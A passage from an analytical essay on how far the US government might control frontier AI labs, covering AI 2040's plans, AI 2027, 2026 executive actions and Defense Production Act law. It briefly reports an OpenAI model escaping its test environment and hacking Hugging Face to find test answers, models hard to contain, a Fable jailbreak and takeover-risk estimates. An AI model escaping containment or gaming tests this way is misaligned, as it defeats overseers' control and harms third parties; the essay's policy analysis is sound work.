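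By the end of the first year, each country is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute. Alexander estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden. Even 1% is a lot of compute. If 2,800 H100-equivalents are 0.001% of the world's total, 1% is 2.8 million. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the hidden chips could work together at 40% of that speed, they could repeat GPT-4's training run in about five hours. The plan assumes that this won't matter much because the open projects would have about 100 times as much compute. According to Alexander, the team estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

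All known chips then go into licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can inspect. Monitoring equipment shows both governments whether anyone is training a forbidden model. The equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks it could be ready in one to two years. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data center.

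Training resumes in 2030 under a ceiling on how capable models may be. The two countries raise the ceiling together until 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, and then hold it there while researchers work on alignment. They could hold it longer if alignment remained unsolved, but Alexander gives several reasons not to move too slowly. Arms control deals tend to collapse, and he notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project would keep working in the meantime, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous models on equipment too small to track.

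The plan also covers what happens if the deal fails. The United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's forces can easily reach them. If the deal collapses, each country could destroy the compute the other has gained since signing, so neither would start the new race with far more than it had before the deal. The authors call this "mutually assured compute destruction".

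### Why companies go on training models

Under Plan A, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them. Each government regulates its own companies, and a company needs to make a convincing safety case (a documented argument that its system is safe enough) before it goes ahead. Governments decide where training may take place and set the ceiling below which companies compete.

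The authors keep the companies because they fear any single controller of very capable AI. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he doesn't want a few chief executives, "or maybe one president", in charge of giant armies of AI geniuses. He would rather see many companies in many countries reach roughly the same level. Merging the American labs would work against this.

The companies do have to publish almost everything about how they design and train models, though customers' conversations stay private. This lets outsiders look for hidden loyalties and unsafe practices, and it helps rival companies catch up. By contrast, protecting algorithmic secrets is one of the main purposes of the Project in *Situational Awareness*. Governments that take similar powers over their labs could therefore use them either to publish the labs' secrets or to protect them.

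Plan A is a very strict form of licensing on the scale of government control. It would also meet the stricter definition of soft nationalization, because officials could block training runs at labs that stayed private and kept competing.

### The alternatives, including a national project

*AI 2040* also sketches what happens if the president chooses differently in 2029. Five of its six authors estimated how likely each course is, and Lifland estimated how likely each is to avoid a takeover by misaligned AI. Hamamoto reports the figures, which Lifland calls rough guesses.

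| Plan | What happens | Chance it happens | Chance of avoiding AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree on a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages China's AI programme and uses the time for safety work | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | Domestic regulation slows the US labs | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | The leading lab slows down by itself, without regulation | 10–20% | 40% |
| D | Labs race at almost full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

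80,000 Hours gives a somewhat higher range of 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. An alternative, Plan S, is an indefinite worldwide shutdown much like MIRI's Halt. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect a shutdown agreement to collapse within about a decade. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that trying it might convince world leaders to switch to Plan S.

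In Plan B, the president announces a coalition under American leadership and offers its members access to frontier AI, while countries that refuse become adversaries. The staff, compute and algorithms of the major US labs go into one national project under the president's ultimate control. Other countries ask how they can check what the project is doing, but the United States won't admit foreign inspectors. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to AI systems or to escalate towards war.

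The authors have "complicated feelings" about this plan. If the government carried it out well, the plan could provide more time for safety work than Plan C. But they think the risk of war is high, and that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and then skip the slowdown.

The 8–15% for Plan B is the probability of a strategy of sabotage, not of a national project. The government could pursue that strategy without merging the labs, and a merger could also happen under another plan. Still, the authors evidently don't regard a government race for dominance as the default, whereas in 2025 MIRI's team called such a project likely.

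### When Washington stays on the sidelines

All five authors who gave estimates consider Plan D the most likely course. Larsen gives it 50%, and the others give it between 25% and 30%. In this scenario the president promises light regulation to prioritize innovation. The government learns about new models from briefings and the documentation companies publish. Its policy on China is to reach superintelligence first.

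In Kokotajlo's description, companies work with the government to put AI systems in charge of military tasks and to build new weapons and robot factories. The government is an important customer, but it does nothing to slow the labs down or supervise their research.

The labs automate coding in early 2030, at which point their research on AI software moves at 5 times its 2026 speed. The multiplier reaches 25 by the middle of the year and 2,000 by the end. Superintelligence arrives in early 2031, slightly later than the 2030 date in the announcement. The multiplier is then 10,000, so one day of research equals about 27 years at the 2026 pace. The story then continues much like the race ending of *AI 2027*.

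MIRI's team found it hard to imagine the government staying out as AI grew more important. Plan D suggests how that could happen. If only about a year passes between automated coding and superintelligence, a hands-off policy doesn't have to last for decades, and officials who intend to step in eventually could be too late.

In Plan C, the US government tries to act and fails. The president promises strong regulation and spends a year in talks with chief executives, China and other governments. China insists on inspecting American data centers, and the United States refuses. The leading lab reluctantly pauses but soon starts again as its competitors catch up. The companies assure the president that they can devote 20% of their compute to safety and stay comfortably ahead of China. The story then joins the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, in which the president takes over the other labs' compute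 only after the intelligence explosion has begun.

Neither Plan C nor Plan D includes regulation that slows the labs before the intelligence explosion. Each author gives Plan C a 10% to 20% chance and Plan D a 25% to 50% chance, so each must give the two together a 35% to 70% chance. People who have spent years writing about government intervention therefore think there is a substantial chance it will come late or not at all.

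### Would a president choose Plan A?

Many critics of Plan A doubt that American politicians would agree to it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. He cites the Plan A authors' own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years. The plan needs the deal to last from 2029 to 2040, so it would have close to an even chance of failing even after both governments had signed.

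This objection is right about what the story can prove. Because the scenario assumes a wise president, it can show at most that the plan would work if somebody chose it. The authors largely accept this, as their low odds suggest. Kokotajlo responds, in a remark to Axios that Mowshowitz quotes, that it is worth recommending what would be good even to an audience that probably won't listen. Another author, Ryan Greenblatt, adds that a partial or badly executed version of the plan would still help.

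Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A, but he thinks critics underestimate how quickly politics can change, as it did during Covid. He had earlier used Covid to argue that the government acts too late. Together, these points suggest that a crisis could make Plan A politically possible only when little time remained to carry it out.

A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement asks why the government doesn't just take over the companies. The reader argues that if AI is the main election issue and voters dislike the people who run the labs, a candidate who promises a takeover could be more popular than any rival with a more complicated plan. The reader also doubts that a president who believed in superintelligence enough to make a deal with China would leave it in private hands. Plan B includes something close to a takeover, but connects it with sabotage. The project doesn't explore a scenario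 in which a president takes over the labs and then makes peace with China, which seems a real gap in its list.

Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, has the opposite worry, that the plan would expand state power in the name of transparency. The authors replied that they don't propose nationalizing AI companies and want to spread power out. They pointed out that the government already has strong powers over the labs, including the Defense Production Act and export controls, and said transparency would let the public see how the government uses them.

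*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that an American politician would reject the deal's mutually assured compute destruction, because China might trigger it on purpose if its own economy depended less on AI chips. A rival's ability to destroy American data centers is easier to understand than the vaguer danger that AI might one day escape control. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of the scenario, objects to its emphasis on a race with China. Larsen replied, according to Mowshowitz, that people in Washington already think and talk in those terms.

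The authors have since moved towards a plan that depends less on diplomacy. In August 2026 they wrote that it may be better for the United States to regulate its own labs first and then invite China to join. Their tentative options include temporarily pausing work to make frontier models more capable, allowing only models at least nine months old to automate AI research, and requiring labs to reserve perhaps 70% of their compute for outside customers. Kokotajlo made a similar proposal to a Senate subcommittee in September, suggesting that the leading labs cut the share of compute they use for AI research from about half to about 10%.

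Regulating at home first would avoid an early fight over Chinese inspectors, which ends the negotiations in Plan C. But the president would have to slow American labs before China had promised anything, and in Plan A the advisers warn that this would let China overtake the United States. The authors answer that Chinese labs would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to train on and fewer advanced American algorithms would leak to them. If the authors are wrong, the president would still need a deal with China and would have a smaller lead to bargain with.

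## Which events would move Washington, and how soon

The table sets the main scenarios side by side. "Before" and "during" refer to the intelligence explosion.

| Scenario | Trigger | Date | Form of control | Who commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Visible AI progress, frightening demonstrations, probably a Chinese spy scandal | Late 2026 to 2028, before or as it begins | Merged project under defense contracts | The national security state |
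| AI 2027, race ending | Leaked memo about a misaligned model | October 2027, during | Joint committee | Officials and executives, then in practice the AI |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | The committee's vote to slow down, which costs the US its lead | November 2027, during | Forced transfer of compute and a merger | Larger committee that includes the president |
| Soft nationalization | A series of security worries | No overall date | Many partial controls | Executives, within official limits |
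| MIRI's US National Project | Officials come to take human-level AI seriously | The years after 2025, before | Increasingly direct control, exact form open | The government |
| AI 2040, Plan A | Job fears, "Mythos moments" and an election | 2029, before | Strict licensing under a deal with China | Companies, below a ceiling that two governments set |
| AI 2040, Plan B | The same election, but a president who chooses sabotage | 2029, before | National project | The president |
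| AI 2040, Plan D | None that leads to control | Never in time | Briefings and contracts | Company executives |

### Early triggers and late ones

The triggers require different amounts of AI progress. A model only has to be good at hacking to frighten the people who defend banks and power grids. Spies can steal a model at any time. A backlash over jobs would come only after companies have replaced a lot of workers. The scandal in *AI 2027* requires a model capable of working against its developers, and by the time OpenBrain has one, AI systems are already doing most of its research. A government that waits for such a scandal will almost inevitably act during the intelligence explosion.

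However, early triggers tend to lead to narrower remedies. Officials who are afraid of hackers want to control who can use a model, but have no obvious reason to care how a lab trains the next one. They would have to care about training if they thought a model was deceiving its developers. So a government could respond early and still have no say over research when the intelligence explosion begins.

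### Are the dates too early?

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published two months after Aschenbrenner's essays, Kannegieter (2024) argued that the prediction of AGI by 2027 rested on several unproven assumptions. He thought that models could not reason about unfamiliar situations. The best model at the time scored 43% on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which people averaged 84%. He also thought that good public training data might run out by about 2028, and that nobody knew how to stop models from inventing facts. An automated researcher that built each experiment on invented results would be useless. Finally, he cited a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could automate work such as their own by 2060. If they were right, the dates in the table above are all decades too early.

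The technical half of this case has weakened since it was made. Within months, OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before answering. Dubach records that scores on a graduate-level science test rose from 60% when Aschenbrenner wrote to 94% by May 2026. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that every barrier the sceptics named was overcome within a couple of years. He thinks the best remaining objection is that models need a large amount of data, but that this matters less for AI research, where labs can generate the data themselves.

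Kannegieter's political warning has held up better. He feared that leaders who believed in a 2027 deadline could justify almost anything, including nationalizing labs, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. In June 2026 the US government briefly took steps similar to the last two, though it cited national security in general terms and was apparently worried about hacking.

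Dubach finds dated forecasts more convincing for computing and energy than for political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict. Aschenbrenner expected the government to guard AI more closely as the stakes rose, and asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. But in May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped a rule on chip exports. That November it approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to an Emirati and a Saudi company, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell some powerful chips to China if the government got a 25% cut.

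All of these decisions came before Claude Mythos. This administration may have made them because it sees AI mainly as business, or because it had not yet seen a model that scared it. The administration's behavior in 2026 suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right.

### Mythos and the June order

The AI model Mythos can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into an attack without human help. According to Habtoor Research, Vice President JD Vance warned AI executives on a call that attackers using such models might disable local hospitals, banks and water plants before the authorities could react. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Shane Tews in an interview that the executive order of June 2026 built on this "Mythos moment".

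The executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2 nearly failed. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the heads of the leading labs to a signing ceremony in May, then canceled it hours beforehand after a few phone calls. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft would have given the government up to 90 days of early access to the most capable models, while some industry officials had asked for 14. The signed version allows 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

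In *AI 2027*, tech industry advisers similarly talk the president out of nationalization. The real industry resisted something far milder and got much of what it wanted.

The order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The section that sets up this process also states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

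The 30 days come before a release to trusted partners, a point often misread, according to a critique in Just Security, an online forum on law and security. The order includes no commitment to a public release, so a developer and the government could agree to keep a model among themselves and a few partners indefinitely.

As written, the order belongs at the bottom of the scale of control, with briefings and voluntary testing. But it is more organised than the 2024 testing agreements, and it puts an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models matter.

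### The fight over Fable

The order left the government's other powers intact. Ten days later, on June 12, the government used one of them, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

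The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

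This is one side's account, and the government has not published its evidence. But more than 100 cybersecurity experts had called for a reversal by June 15, when Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department, according to *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026). The White House cleared both models after a security review, and access was returning by July 1, according to *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (Ticong, 2026).

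For less than three weeks, a company needed the government's permission to sell a finished product. This was in effect licensing, though it applied to one company and came after the release.

A more lasting arrangement may have followed. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which organisations could use their strongest hacking models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026) cites a July CNBC report that both companies' lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this. If the sources are right, officials were licensing the customers of at least two labs within two months of an order that disclaimed licensing.

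In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander credits *AI 2027* with predicting "something like the fight over Fable". He explains this in a footnote that quotes his own commentary from April 2025. There, he expected AI hacking to scare people before AI-enabled biological weapons did, because models were improving especially fast at coding, hackers don't need laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He predicted that a model that mastered cyberwarfare would create intense pressure for the government to step in. He thought AI companies would end up in the same category as uranium miners, but he didn't expect full nationalization.

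So Alexander was right about which fear would come first and roughly how the government would react. He did not predict the use of export controls or a dispute over a jailbreak, and *AI 2027* gets the politics of such a dispute wrong. In its story, the leading lab has the president's support and puts a dangerous model on sale in July 2027 without official approval, whereas the real government pulled a model from sale a year before that.

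Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the administration seems "more willing to bring the foot down on the companies than I expected", and that he now has a little more hope about governance. But he suspects that personalities played a part and that the White House might be gentler if OpenAI were in the lead. This is a serious qualification, since the Pentagon was in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The episode shows that the government can stop a release, but it is less clear whether it would do the same to a lab it liked.

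### The NSA and code-breaking

Next, the administration reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in this work. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. It is unclear whether all of them paused the work.

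The *New York Times* had reported a similar request days earlier. It said the NSA also wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research* (Faisal, 2026). But on December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

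Two news organisations separately reported the request, but both relied on unnamed sources. The discovery behind it is better established, because OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some current encryption. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat.

The reported request, if real, was still only a request, so it belongs with the weakest forms of control. But it differs from everything else the government did in 2026 because it affected what labs may investigate. In *AI 2027*, officials get no say over research until October 2027, when they gain it through the Oversight Committee. The reported request came about a year earlier, without a scandal, and covered one field.

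VandeHei makes a larger claim, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. If he is right, this is effectively licensing. If officials could do it at most of the leading labs, Cheng and Katzke's forecast would look very accurate, even on the stricter definition of soft nationalization. VandeHei doesn't say which labs or how many models were involved.

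Secrecy is a problem for anyone trying to test these forecasts. If VandeHei is right, the public record shows less control than there is.

### Theft without stolen weights

Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both include Chinese spying at the labs. The closest public event in 2026 was instead an accusation of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On September 8, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The technique is common and not illegal in itself, though the American labs' terms restrict using it to build competitors.

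A company can distil a model without access to its weights by sending it many questions, as any customer could. Guards at data centers and security clearances for staff, the remedies in both scenarios, would do little to stop this. A government that wanted to prevent distillation would have to control who may buy access and monitor how they use it. This kind of theft is therefore a reason to restrict customers, but not to merge labs.

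It also did not produce a shock like the one Aschenbrenner imagined. The agencies issued a public advisory, which imposes no control on any American lab. One reason may be that the harm is hard to measure. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one US official says distillation is the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several.

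None of this refutes the forecast that discovering a theft of weights would prompt the government to intervene. A theft could also go undiscovered, or officials could discover it and keep it secret.

Fear of theft may already have influenced Washington, though not on its own. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worried that China could steal the labs' work on encryption and use it to break codes itself. The new capability caused the alarm, and poor security at the labs made it more urgent. This is close to Aschenbrenner's reasoning, although he expected a much bigger response.

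### Public alarm and warnings from inside the labs

Americans are worried about AI, but that worry does not yet amount to the political pressure in the scenarios. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of adults held that view, while 8% thought development was too slow. A September poll by Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data. In the scenario *AI 2027*, one American in five names AI as the country's most important problem. That is a higher bar than concern, because people can worry about AI and still vote on other issues, such as food prices.

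The White House's public response to this mood was mild. Trump hosted AI executives in late September and announced that they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would effectively police itself. On October 4 he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Neither step went beyond the lowest level of the scale. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. If so, fear of hacking did more than the polls to bring about the task force.

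Popular anger could also lead the government to take stakes in AI companies, which few of the scenarios consider. In June Trump said he was open to partial public ownership of these companies, an idea he shared with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. People who resent the labs' profits may be satisfied with a share of them. Although ownership is the last item on the scale of control, officials would learn nothing about how a lab trains its models by buying a small stake to appease the public.

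AI company employees have also issued warnings. In July more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had models that were hard to contain in tests.

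This sounds a lot like the leak in *AI 2027*, but the leaked memo there contains evidence about one named model that the company is still using, and Congress can demand that evidence. A letter about the pace of research and a report of unnamed employees' fears are easier to dismiss. The NSA issued its denial only two weeks after the Axios report, which is too soon to conclude that the report changed nothing.

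A real accident may be a better test of what would move Washington. Before late July, an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo considers this worse than any misbehavior that *AI 2027* had predicted for 2026. He notes that senators and members of Congress are talking more about losing control of AI, but he doesn't mention any resulting new control over the labs. The known response to a model hacking on its own initiative was mostly talk, whereas the government took a model off the market because somebody might misuse it to hack.

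Existing institutions may explain that difference. The NSA and the export control office have long dealt with hackers and foreign buyers, and already had the staff and legal powers to act against them. No agency has comparable experience with a model that escapes. This is a guess, but it would explain why Washington has responded faster to capability shocks than to safety scandals, and it gives a reason to doubt that a leaked memo would lead to a joint committee within weeks.

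### Scoring the dated predictions

Some of the forecasts have come due. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness: shocking jumps in AI capabilities | 2025/26 | Happened |
| Situational Awareness: key secrets leak to China | By June 2026 | Unknown, since good spies leave little evidence |
| Situational Awareness: Washington turns sombre and considers a Manhattan Project | 2026/27 | Partly happened |
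| Situational Awareness: The Project gets under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Open, with no merger in sight |
| AI 2027: coding agents take over quickly | Early 2026 | Happened, in Alexander's judgement |
| AI 2027: the Pentagon contracts directly with the leading lab | Late 2026 | Happened early, with OpenAI's deal of June 2025 |
| AI 2027: China steals the leading model's weights | Early 2027 | Open |
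| AI 2027: officials join the management of the leading lab | October 2027 | Open |
| AI 2040: Congress passes an AI Transparency Act | 2027 | Open |

The prediction of a sombre mood was only partly right. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up science with AI at the Energy Department's laboratories. Dubach notes that the order explicitly used Manhattan Project language, but the mission was not a project to build AGI. The alarm of 2026 was real, but it concerned hacking and codes, and officials responded by restricting and reviewing AI labs' models rather than proposing to build superintelligence themselves.

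Congress, which *AI 2027* mostly leaves out, has taken a small step toward preparing for AGI. A December 2025 law, listed in the AGORA database as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to plan for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee is supposed to work out how the armed forces should use AGI and defend against it, but it has no power over the labs. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and may be the first public sign of whether the Pentagon thinks it needs such power. The committee's authority ends in December 2027.

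Cheng and Katzke gave no overall dates, so their forecast can't be judged late. The events of 2026 fit their account better than they fit The Project, because officials used several partial controls and left the labs separate. But The Project would probably have started the same way, and Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028.

### The revised dates

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. This isn't directly comparable with the medians for AGI that the *AI 2027* team gave at publication, but it can be roughly compared with the story. If full automation corresponds to the arrival of Agent-4 in September 2027, his median is about 15 months later than the story's date. Delaying the rest of the story by the same amount would put the first big government briefing in May 2028 and the Oversight Committee in January 2029, when a new president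 takes office.

The real government acted earlier than that timetable. In 2026 it was examining unreleased models and stopping releases, while the expected date of the intelligence explosion moved later. Officials may therefore have two years or more of practice before AI systems take over the research, much more than officials get in *AI 2027*. Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz both expected the government to respond late, but they were wrong at least about hacking.

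The same median makes Plan A less likely to work, because the plan depends on a president who takes office in 2029 and acts before the explosion. Kokotajlo estimates about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before that president is sworn in. In that case, the current administration would make the decisions, and its main interventions so far have been about hacking.

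## Whether the government could take control by law and in practice

The controls that the US government used in 2026 left the labs with their weights, staff and chips. Scenarios with stronger government control go much further. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the president moves most of five companies' compute to a sixth company in about a month, and The Project and Plan B put whole labs under one command. A president who wanted to do either would need a law that allowed it, and would then have to keep the machines running and the researchers working.

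### The Defense Production Act, title by title

The scenarios usually rely on the Defense Production Act (DPA). Grabow (2026) writes in *The Defense Production Act* that presidents of both parties have used the law under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. President Biden already applied it to AI when he made labs report on their training runs. AI therefore probably counts as national defense under the Act, but it is less clear what the Act lets a president order a company to do.

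Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers to compel companies. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief in support of Anthropic, analyses them in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). The first power lets the government place priority orders, known as rated orders, which a company has to fill before its other orders. The Pentagon uses this power routinely, including for software. If the government used it on an AI lab, it would get priority access to the same model that other customers get.

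The second power goes further. The president can make a capable company accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War. Presidents have barely used it since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites. Its outer limits are therefore largely untested.

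There are two reasons to expect limits on government control. Courts have become sceptical when the executive claims vast powers from ambiguous laws, and the Supreme Court recently struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs on this ground. Commerce Department rules also let a company reject a rated order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise.

Title III, the financing power, lets the government install its own equipment in private plants, but it can't force a lab to do anything. A president could use it to put government chips in a private data center if the owner agreed. The sums are usually small, though. The $150 million that the Department of Energy offered refineries in October is one twenty-thousandth of the $3 trillion that five big technology companies had committed to future spending by then, by Bloomberg's count.

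Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government collect information from companies. It also provides for voluntary agreements, which give competitors a defense against antitrust claims. Labs could therefore pool their safety research or compute at the government's request with less legal risk.

| Power | Effect on data centers | Effect on model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Title I, priority orders | Government work comes first if the owner sells computing time | Priority access to a model already on sale |
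| Title I, compelled contracts and allocation | Probably control over their use, much less clearly a change of owner | Doubtful and untested |
| Title III, financing | Purchase or investment by agreement | Purchase by agreement |
| Title VII, information and voluntary agreements | Reports, and pooling by agreement | Reports, and sharing by agreement |

### Controlling a data center without owning it

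The Defense Production Act's definition of facilities includes buildings, so the president can probably direct the use of a data center. The power to allocate facilities probably doesn't extend to taking ownership of them. Until 1953 the Act had a separate requisition power, which would have been unnecessary if allocating facilities already included taking them.

Model weights are even harder to obtain under the Act. The government's best argument may be that the Act's definition of materials includes some technical information. A lab could respond that this means information that helps people use a product, whereas the weights are the product itself. It could also argue that it has never sold the weights to anyone.

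However, many labs rent much of their compute from cloud companies, and a president could exploit this without touching the labs' own property. Cloud companies are in the business of selling computing time, so they couldn't easily refuse a rated order for it. A contractor with a rated order also passes the rating on to its suppliers. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's Pentagon contract has the highest rating from late 2026. OpenBrain could in principle use this to get computing time from Amazon or Microsoft ahead of rival labs, as long as it needed the compute for the government's work.

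The Act protects a cloud company from damages if it breaks other contracts to comply. The rival labs would probably get no compensation from the government either. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government didn't have to compensate a customer whose steel supply it had diverted to the war effort. A president who wanted to concentrate compute would therefore have a stronger legal basis for giving orders to cloud providers than for seizing labs.

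### The steel mills and the duty to pay

A president might claim that an emergency lets him act without a statute. President Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War, when a strike threatened steel production. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, and the companies sued. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given Truman the power to seize the mills.

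Later courts have relied mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's approval, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labor disputes. A president who seized AI labs today would have a similar problem, since Congress let the requisition power lapse. The president's lawyers would reply that the allocation power counts as Congress's approval, and the case would then depend on how far that power goes.

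One of the seizure laws that Truman chose not to use still exists. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses to fill a military order, but only for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces. The law would be hard to apply to an AI model that also has commercial uses.

Congress could pass a new law. President Wilson took control of the railroads in December 1917 under a statute from the previous year, and Congress then decided how much to pay their owners. The government returned the railroads in 1920. The railroad takeover is a better precedent for The Project than the atomic bomb in one respect, because it involved a huge existing industry with shareholders and customers.

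Even when a seizure is lawful, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally market value, for private property it takes for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so the requirement could well apply to model weights and algorithms. But the government can take possession before it pays, and owners can then sue for the money, which can take years. The duty to pay would therefore do less to stop a takeover in a crisis than a ruling that the president had no authority to order it.

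### AI 2027's transfer, with and without consent

If the five chief executives in *AI 2027* refused to give up their compute, the president could require their companies to sell computing time for OpenBrain's government work, and would have a fair chance of winning in court. He would have a much weaker case for making them hand over the data centers permanently. He also couldn't make them accept the token payments in the story, because the Act doesn't authorize price controls without further approval from Congress.

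A president who seized data centers might get what he wanted from them before the courts made him return them. Three weeks after Truman seized the steel mills, a district judge ordered him to give them back, but an appeals court suspended the order the next day. The government kept control until the Supreme Court ruled, 55 days after the seizure. At the 20-fold research speed that OpenBrain reaches in the slowdown ending, 55 days would equal about three years of ordinary research.

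If the chief executives agree, as they do in the story, most of these problems disappear. But they don't own the companies. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders must vote on a sale of all or substantially all of a company's assets. A diversified company such as Google could probably sell its AI compute without a vote. A company that does little except AI might need one, and its investors would certainly ask why its directors had accepted a token price.

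The Act shields companies from damages for complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. An executive who wants to cooperate therefore has a reason to ask the president for an order. This may explain why the president in *AI 2027* uses the Act for a deal that everyone in the room supports.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government has never tried to take over a frontier lab. The closest it has come is its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the terms on which the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Judge Rita Lin sets out much of the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

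Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see how the Defense Department used the model. The department had accepted the limits, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

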